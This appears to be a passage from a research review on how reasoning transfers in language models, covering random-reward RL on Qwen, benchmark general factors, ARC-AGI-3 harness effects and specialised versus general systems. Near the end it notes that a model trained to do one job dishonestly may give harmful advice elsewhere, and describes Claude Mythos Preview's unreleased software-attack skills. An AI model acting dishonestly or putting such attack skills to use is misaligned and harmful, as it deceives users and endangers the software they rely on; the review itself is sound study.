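Some models improve even when the rewards are meaningless, which is evidence for the importance of pretraining. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. The model family also improved when they rewarded wrong answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the skills or memories behind the gain.

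The effect did not hold across model families. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. One explanation for the Qwen model's gain is clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token. Random rewards should favour no behaviour on average, but clipping may slightly bias a model towards what it already does most. The Qwen model often reasoned in the style of computer code, which may suit mathematics problems.

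Contamination may also be responsible. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that bad rewards can lead a Qwen model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

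A third explanation is that bad rewards harm stronger models less. In work cited by *Checking the Checkers*, the bias from clipping was too small to explain the gains, and some models outside the Qwen family also improved. The studies are hard to compare because they used different prompts. For example, the prompt in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) told the model to put its answer in a box, where the checker would look for it.

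*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested more directly whether the starting model matters by training two saved versions of OLMo 2, from different points in its development, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The two versions produced different results over 16 paired runs, so luck in which answers received rewards cannot fully explain the difference. Correct rewards may still teach a model something, but a gain on an old test with one Qwen model is poor evidence of new reasoning.

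### A controlled study of three training stages

Nobody knows everything in a large model's pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell what RLVR added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. A problem might ask how many elephants are in a zoo, given several statements about other animals. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same calculation can appear in a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

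In the main experiment, the model trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem (pass@128), it solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then used RLVR on about 200,000 problems, trying four ranges of difficulty. On problems with up to 10 operations, RLVR improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, similar to what Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on the harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations. The study reports gains of up to 42 points when the difficulty is well chosen. Training only on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little.

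The team next varied the share of school problems in the model's pretraining before RLVR. The rest of the pretraining data was zoo problems of every difficulty.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RLVR | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, simplest type only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, simplest type only | 50% | Strong transfer, up to 20 operations |
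| 1%, simplest type only | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, simplest type only | 10% | Strong transfer |
| 0.1%, all difficulties | None | Substantial transfer |

When school problems made up one per cent of pretraining, about 100 million tokens, RLVR could extend the methods learned on zoo problems to difficult school problems, provided that at least about a tenth of the RLVR problems were also about schools. A tenth as much school data was enough when it covered every difficulty, even if RLVR included no school problems. The amount of school data needed in pretraining therefore depends on what the examples contain.

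These figures do not apply directly to law or medicine. Moving from a zoo to a school changes the words but not the arithmetic, so this is near transfer. The model pretrained without school problems had not seen even their vocabulary, whereas a real base model's pretraining data includes the vocabulary of almost every subject. The results do show that RLVR can combine simple skills into longer solutions, and that it may fail if pretraining leaves out one of those skills.

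Zhang and colleagues also tested midtraining on problems of the same difficulty as in RLVR. They compared the stages using equal computation, counting six attempts at one RLVR problem as roughly equivalent to training on 20,000 tokens of text. Midtraining followed by RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Giving RLVR a small share of the computation produced the best single-attempt accuracy on moderately hard problems, while a larger share worked better on the hardest ones. With more computation, however, RLVR alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. How early a developer should introduce worked examples therefore depends partly on what they want to improve.

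### Results from 2026 and larger models

More recent work tracks which individual problems a model gains and loses during training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), models trained with RLVR solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The number of gains may be too high, because the base model would probably have solved a few of these problems in a fresh set of attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows how selecting problems by past results can mislead. On eight problems chosen because a modified model had solved them, that model's accuracy fell from 9.4 to 3.6 per cent when it made more attempts.

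The overtraining study also found, without picking out problems afterwards, that training only on a group of problems with no successes in eight attempts raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and found that most of the method's advantage came from preserving the model's ability to solve them. That experiment used one model family and two mathematics tests, but it suggests that some of the narrowing is avoidable.

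Evidence on larger models is limited. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RLVR's advantage over imitation was much smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and attributed the remaining advantage to more efficient sampling. But its tests included school mathematics on which the larger RLVR model already scored about 88 per cent, which left little room to detect a new ability.

Programming agents provide evidence from longer and more realistic tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), half of the base model's failed runs on one benchmark passed at least 86 per cent of the required tests. After training, the typical run on that benchmark took 98 steps instead of 150. The base model could already do most of the work, so RLVR could make a large practical difference by helping it finish.

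The claim that RLVR can never take a model beyond its base is now hard to defend, especially after the Manufactoria experiment. Yue's narrower finding still stands. In subjects that pretraining covered well, ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, and it often loses some rare ones. Pretraining therefore appears to supply most of the components of general reasoning, while formal training can combine them into solutions that the base model almost never reached. No pass@k comparison here used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on the strongest commercial systems because their developers do not release the base models.

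## Correlations among benchmark scores

The developers of the strongest commercial systems publish the finished systems' scores on many benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, even in distant domains. Researchers summarise this pattern with a general factor, as psychologists do for people's test scores. Some think the factor reflects a general ability in the models, while others think it mostly reflects how developers build them.

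### How researchers extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that no test counts for more because its scores vary more. Then they calculate a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between each pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 if they are unrelated. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how well a single number can summarize all the scores.

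Suppose that tests of mathematics, law and programming all correlate with one another at 0.8. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. The three tests are equally related, so the first component weights them equally. Its variance, called its eigenvalue, is 1 for a test's own variance plus 0.8 for each of the other two tests:

share explained = (1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 87 per cent

Even if the tests were unrelated, the first component would explain a third of the variance, and more in a small sample, where some tests would correlate by chance. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random or shuffled scores. They usually keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95 per cent of those from the random data.

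Correlations do not measure how high the scores are. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 per cent in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 per cent at using a computer, the correlation is 1, although all three are poor at using a computer.

### How much one factor explains

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 open models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to form four groups matching categories of human ability, but that structure did not work. They settled on one with a general factor and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

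Because of that second factor, the 66 per cent is not directly comparable with the share of variance that a first principal component explains. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first component would explain at least (1 + 11 × 0.73) ÷ 12, or 75 per cent.

More recent studies give similar or higher figures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79 per cent for a set of frontier models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent on five benchmarks, using the 19 models that had scores on all five.

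Studies with a wider range of tests often find more than one dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half of the variance across 39 benchmarks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found a few factors resembling separate skills across 44 benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with fewer than a quarter of the entries filled. Two dimensions explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the parts of the table with no gaps. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors partly because their tests did not cover enough of the relevant abilities.

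### How the factor could arise without a general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

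For example, a developer might train each year's model on mathematics and, separately, on law. If the mathematics scores over three years are 40, 60 and 80 and the law scores are 30, 50 and 70, they correlate perfectly even if training in one subject did not raise scores in the other. Similarly, in Wu's experiment with five domains, training on a mixture raised scores in both mathematics and instruction following, although training on either alone barely improved the other.

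Krakauer points out that different companies' models also learn from much of the same web text, and that developers try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Both can make scores rise together.

Scores may correlate because the tests are alike. In HellaSwag, a model chooses a plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it chooses the word that fits a sentence. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag as a reasoning test and WinoGrande as a reading test, but the two correlated at 0.95. Their three tests of specialist knowledge, which all consisted of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, correlated at 0.98 or more.

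The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce a general factor even if people had no general ability. Suppose there are 100 independent small skills, all equally important, and each test uses 80 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 64 skills, so their correlation is 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8. The first component of three such tests would explain 87 per cent of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though no general ability is involved. Thomson's argument is close to the theory of identical elements.

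### Separating ability from model size

Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations. Epoch AI gives the example of models released between 2019 and 2025, which would rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. To allow for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark by release date and analysed only how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the general trend over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

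In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) focused on model size instead, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. He fitted an S-shaped curve predicting each task's scores from the number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 for the raw scores to 0.48 for these differences.

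Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. His preferred model lets size influence abilities and relates abilities to scores through an S-shaped curve. In this model the large factor disappeared, and the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. When he used the curve without size, they accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have split the factor, and adding size made little difference.

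The drop in the average correlation is better evidence that size matters, but the remaining 0.48 is about as high as the correlation among people's test scores. Some of it may reflect the amount and quality of training data, which the number of parameters does not measure. But if size makes models better by raising a general ability, removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability's effect. The comparison can't show which of these is happening.

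Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor may reflect a common efficiency in processing information and solving problems. They acknowledge that their tests were fairly similar and included no spatial problems, but they do not think this explains the whole result. The verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test also resemble one another, yet they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Long tests give more reliable scores, which raises correlations, but the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling the factor intelligence because it may reflect learned expertise.

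Krakauer's analysis restricted to seven models released from April to September 2024 provides further support. One component still explained 77 per cent of the variance on five benchmarks, although the period was too short for the general trend over time to have much effect. Those models may still differ in size and in how much training they received across all domains, so the result is compatible with both of Epoch AI's explanations.

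### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He analysed models from each release period separately, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Number of models | Variance explained by the first component |
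|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent means little because the last figure rests on only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component explained 64 per cent or more in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. Krakauer says that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

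Saturation could also weaken correlations. When nearly every new model scores above 90 per cent on school mathematics, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which does not correlate with scores on other benchmarks. The 79 per cent figure in *One Capability or Many?* also suggests that one factor still dominates among recent frontier models.

Krakauer gives another argument for specialisation. After removing the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one skill come partly at the expense of others. But removing a component that weights five tests almost equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above its expected score on one test must be below it on others. Five such sets of remainders have an average correlation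 of about −0.25 even when the skills do not compete.

The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated after the removal, as did school mathematics and programming. This may reflect a difference between hard and routine problems, but the second component explained only 7 per cent of the variance.

Epoch AI also found a small second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models with high scores on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating software over many steps, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The work on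 programming may still have affected their mathematics, because nobody knows how the same models would have scored without it.

### Uneven performance across domains

AI skills can improve together while remaining at very different levels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures skill level by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes human professionals. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons on nine benchmarks.

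The method assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. With METR's usual slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would therefore complete about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks.

A model's horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing about as fast as those in programming and were only about two years behind. Horizons in self-driving doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in programming and mathematics.

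These figures are rough because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and METR had to assume the slope of the curve where only a total score was available. A short horizon also does not always mean poor reasoning. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its creators, although models did just as badly on another benchmark where they could read the structure of the web page instead.

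The horizon lengths are out of date, but METR still expects large differences between domains. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026, describes AI capabilities as "jagged" and predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude.

Unevenness can also be described by scoring a model separately on categories of human ability. Psychologists often use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places a general factor above broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and visual processing. Krakauer cites a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses this theory to define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Separate scores can reveal a weakness that an average hides. But the categories come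 from studies of people, and Ilić and Gignac did not recover the four groups they expected, which suggests that models' abilities may divide differently.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on tasks psychologists use to measure particular abilities. One was Raven's matrices, in which a person works out the missing pattern in a grid. People scored about 81 per cent with pictures and 44 per cent with text symbols, while the models generally did better with text. In another task, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it could already rule out. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 with images plus a text description of the same information.

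The models' average scores on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. Their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmark averages. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but Haznitrama and colleagues' results suggest that a strong general factor among standard benchmarks may not extend to a task unlike them.

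### Predicting scores and predicting the effects of training

Correlations are useful for prediction even when their cause is unknown. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* estimates a model's missing scores from its known ones, with a median error of 4.6 points. A developer can use such estimates to decide which tests to run on a new model.

These predictions depend on the new model having a similar training mixture to the earlier ones. O'Brien's models were trained without hazardous biology, so correlations among ordinary models would have wrongly predicted that they would score normally in that subject. Skills have risen together in the models developers have chosen to build, but only a controlled experiment can show whether training on one skill raises another.

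## Unfamiliar tasks, and specialised against general systems

Performance on a task that the developer did not prepare a model for is better evidence of transfer than performance on a familiar benchmark. As the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), enough training data or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at almost any chosen task, even if it can do nothing else. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. To judge that efficiency, a tester has to know what the system started with, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

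Suppose two people become equally skilled at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent if both started with similar knowledge. If the first had spent years playing a nearly identical game, the comparison would show very little about who is more intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people mean by the word. The objection matters little here because transfer does not depend on how people define intelligence.

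### Learning an unknown game

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests around this definition. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based video games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions to see what they do, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how objects behave, and people with no preparation solved all of them.

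The score depends on how many actions the model needs to finish each level, compared with a person:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so there is no penalty for longer reasoning between moves. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game the model needs but does not account for what it learned in training, whereas Chollet's definition would require both.

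The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best score at launch was 0.37 per cent. After ARC Prize revised the scores, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.50 per cent. Buntz (2026) gives the same figure in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human count. Under that limit, finishing a level would earn at least 4 per cent, so an average below 1 per cent means the models finished very few levels.

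Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results in per cent for two test arrangements.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
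| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard scores for the last three models come from a single news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, so they are less certain than the other scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher scores for those models without naming the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the score obtained with the provider's settings.

### What the harness changes

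A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes back the model's moves, and controls what information carries over between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

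Most of the 37-point gap between the two Astra scores is probably due to memory. It cannot be due to a difference in what training transferred, because both scores come from the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent on the standard harness at maximum effort. The lower score therefore does not show that over a third of the games were too hard for Astra to work out.

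The standard test still measures a useful skill, since deciding what to write down is part of solving a long problem. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with notes alone. The standard harness also tests every company's model under the same conditions, whereas the adapter shows what users can get from a particular model.

Confusing the two can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. OpenAI had already obtained 38.3 per cent from Sol by preserving its reasoning and condensing its history. That score and the 7.8 may come from different sets of games, since 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8 but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled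 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to a threefold increase.

Some harnesses do contain solutions. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-designed harness scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness's designers had supplied a strategy that did not transfer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the results state the settings and the cost.

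### Practice on similar games

A game can be new to a model even when its type is familiar. Earlier ARC tests used static puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first of these tests in December 2024. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had published them for that purpose, but training on them made the test closer to near transfer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's report on its previous contest, concluded that models' reasoning still depended on what their training covered. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the new games, warns that developers can overfit to even a carefully built set of static puzzles by training on data aimed at it.

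The same problem may affect ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility but gives no proof. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

Witness is a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, roughly level with Fable 5, although it had beaten Anthropic's Fable-class models by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, though the results can't show what Anthropic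 trained on.

ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that models cannot memorise them all, but a developer can still create thousands of similar games and train a model on them. A high score after such training would still show that the model can learn new rules within the genre, which takes more than recall. It would be weaker evidence that the model could do an unfamiliar job in an office or laboratory.

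Astra's methods suggest one way formal training might help. It wrote game rules and plans in a compact notation resembling algebra and code. In a separate harness that let it run programs, it built a maze solver for the game with guards, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Opus 5 had also translated games into equations. These methods look like transfer from mathematics and programming, but ARC Prize could not test versions of the two models without that training.

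Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline is the median among people who completed the level. The launch version used a harder baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

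### Small changes to familiar problems

Researchers can also test transfer by changing problems that models already solve. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates. They filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 versions of the test. Most models did worse on average on these versions than on the original questions, and Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best version than on its worst.

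That spread is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 4 points. Across 50 such tests, chance alone could easily put more than 12 points between its best and worst scores. The falls in average score are better evidence, but they were tiny for some stronger models, and larger numbers can make a sum harder even with the same method.

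Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. On such problems, GPT-4o scored about 32 points lower than on the original test, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 17 points lower. Some people might also assume that a detail in a school problem is there for a reason, so not every error shows a failure to understand the arithmetic.

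*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions and stronger models. The researchers changed 279 competition problems in two ways, one that kept the original method valid and one that made it fail. On the second set, scores fell by 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of the altered problems were probably harder in themselves, but the researchers also found models applying the old method where it no longer worked.

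Those models are now old, and their scores do not show how the strongest 2026 systems would perform on the same tests. The Witness results suggest that a much stronger model can still have difficulty with unfamiliar combinations, though these results come from one private benchmark and predate Astra.

### Controlled shifts away from the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained very small models from scratch on artificial word puzzles, so that they controlled exactly which problems were new to the models. One puzzle operation replaces each letter with another further along the alphabet, and the other rotates the letters, so that FARM becomes ARMF. The models learned to apply two operations in a row, writing out each step.

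The models were almost perfect when tested on combinations they had trained on, but they almost always failed when they had trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth. Accuracy also fell sharply when the words were longer or shorter than in training. A little further training on the new kind of problem restored performance. Zhao and colleagues concluded that written-out reasoning can be a pattern learned from the training data rather than the use of a general rule.

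The experiment shows that writing out steps does not guarantee a general method, but its results are a poor basis for predicting what large models will do. Training on three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely. Large models are trained on a great many combinations of instructions in ordinary text and code. Even the 100-million-parameter models in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment, which were trained on more varied problems, could learn to solve longer problems than those in their pretraining data.

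*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used real mathematics and distinguished three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory generalisation means using a known method on a more complex problem of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an 8-sided one. Compositional generalisation means combining methods learned separately. Transformative generalisation means replacing a familiar method with a different one, as when a pupil who has always added numbers one at a time notices that the numbers from 1 to 100 form 50 pairs that each total 101.

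OMEGA trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on problems generated for each kind of test. Exploratory generalisation improved considerably, compositional much less, and transformative hardly at all. This agrees with the other evidence on near and far transfer, but the transformative result partly reflects the rewards used in training. If the familiar method solves every training problem, the model gets no extra reward for finding another.

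The team also tested larger commercial models of the time without further training. These models became less accurate as problems grew more complex, but this alone does not show that a model lacks the method, because errors accumulate over longer solutions. The training experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those that later learned the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Specialised and general systems in programming contests

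If reasoning transfers well, a general system might match one built for a particular domain. OpenAI compared the two in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025). It built the specialised system, o1-ioi, by giving the general model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming and a hand-designed procedure for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. For each part of a problem, the procedure generated 10,000 programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose which to submit.

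At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. o3, a later general model, scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had no procedure designed for the contest, although OpenAI still generated many solutions and selected 50 to submit. On some problems, o3 wrote a slow but simple program to check a faster program's answers, a form of testing that engineers had built into o1-ioi.

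Ratings from Codeforces, a programming contest site, help to separate specialisation from general progress.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, with the designed procedure | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's score, which is a very good result for a model of that generation. The next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without specialisation. In the olympiad comparison, the models had the same problems and submission limit, but they differed in age and in the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not report results for a specialised version of o3, which might have done better still.

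OpenAI had trained o3 heavily on tasks with checkable answers, including programming, so the model had not learned to program only from training on general text. Its success shows that one model can be excellent at programming and useful in other domains, but not that training in those domains produced its programming skill.

### From formal proofs to ordinary prose

Olympiad mathematics seems to show the same move towards general systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2, which specialises in geometry. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions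 of four and a half hours.

In 2025 an advanced version of Google's general Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported that an experimental general model also solved five problems and earned the same score, with former medallists grading its proofs.

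Only the form of the contest and its marking scale stayed the same. The problems were different, the models were a year newer, and neither company disclosed how much computation the 2025 models used. Gemini was a general model, but Google had also given it a good deal of specialised training, using theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

The specialised systems had broad training too, since AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model. Formal methods also continued to improve, and in 2025 the company Harmonic reported solving five of the six problems with proofs checked in Lean. General models had therefore caught up with systems built around formal proof, but the results do not show that prose is a better medium for mathematical reasoning.

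In a more recent case, the 2026 ARC contest winner on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of static puzzles, scored 91.25 per cent with a purpose-built system that used open models and no internet connection, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, though the contest used a different set of hidden puzzles. Faisal also reports that a model of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Specialised systems can therefore still achieve a great deal with few resources when developers know the type of task, but general systems have the advantage when developers do not.

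## Dangerous skills and conduct that spread from other training

A general system can learn skills its developer never set out to teach, including harmful ones such as breaking into computers. A model that has learned to do one job dishonestly may also start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Skills and conduct can both transfer, but they seem to do so in different ways.

### A general model that could attack software

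In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but decided not to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at attacking software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that more than 40 organisations received access so they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the model's cybersecurity skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements make it better at repairing flaws.

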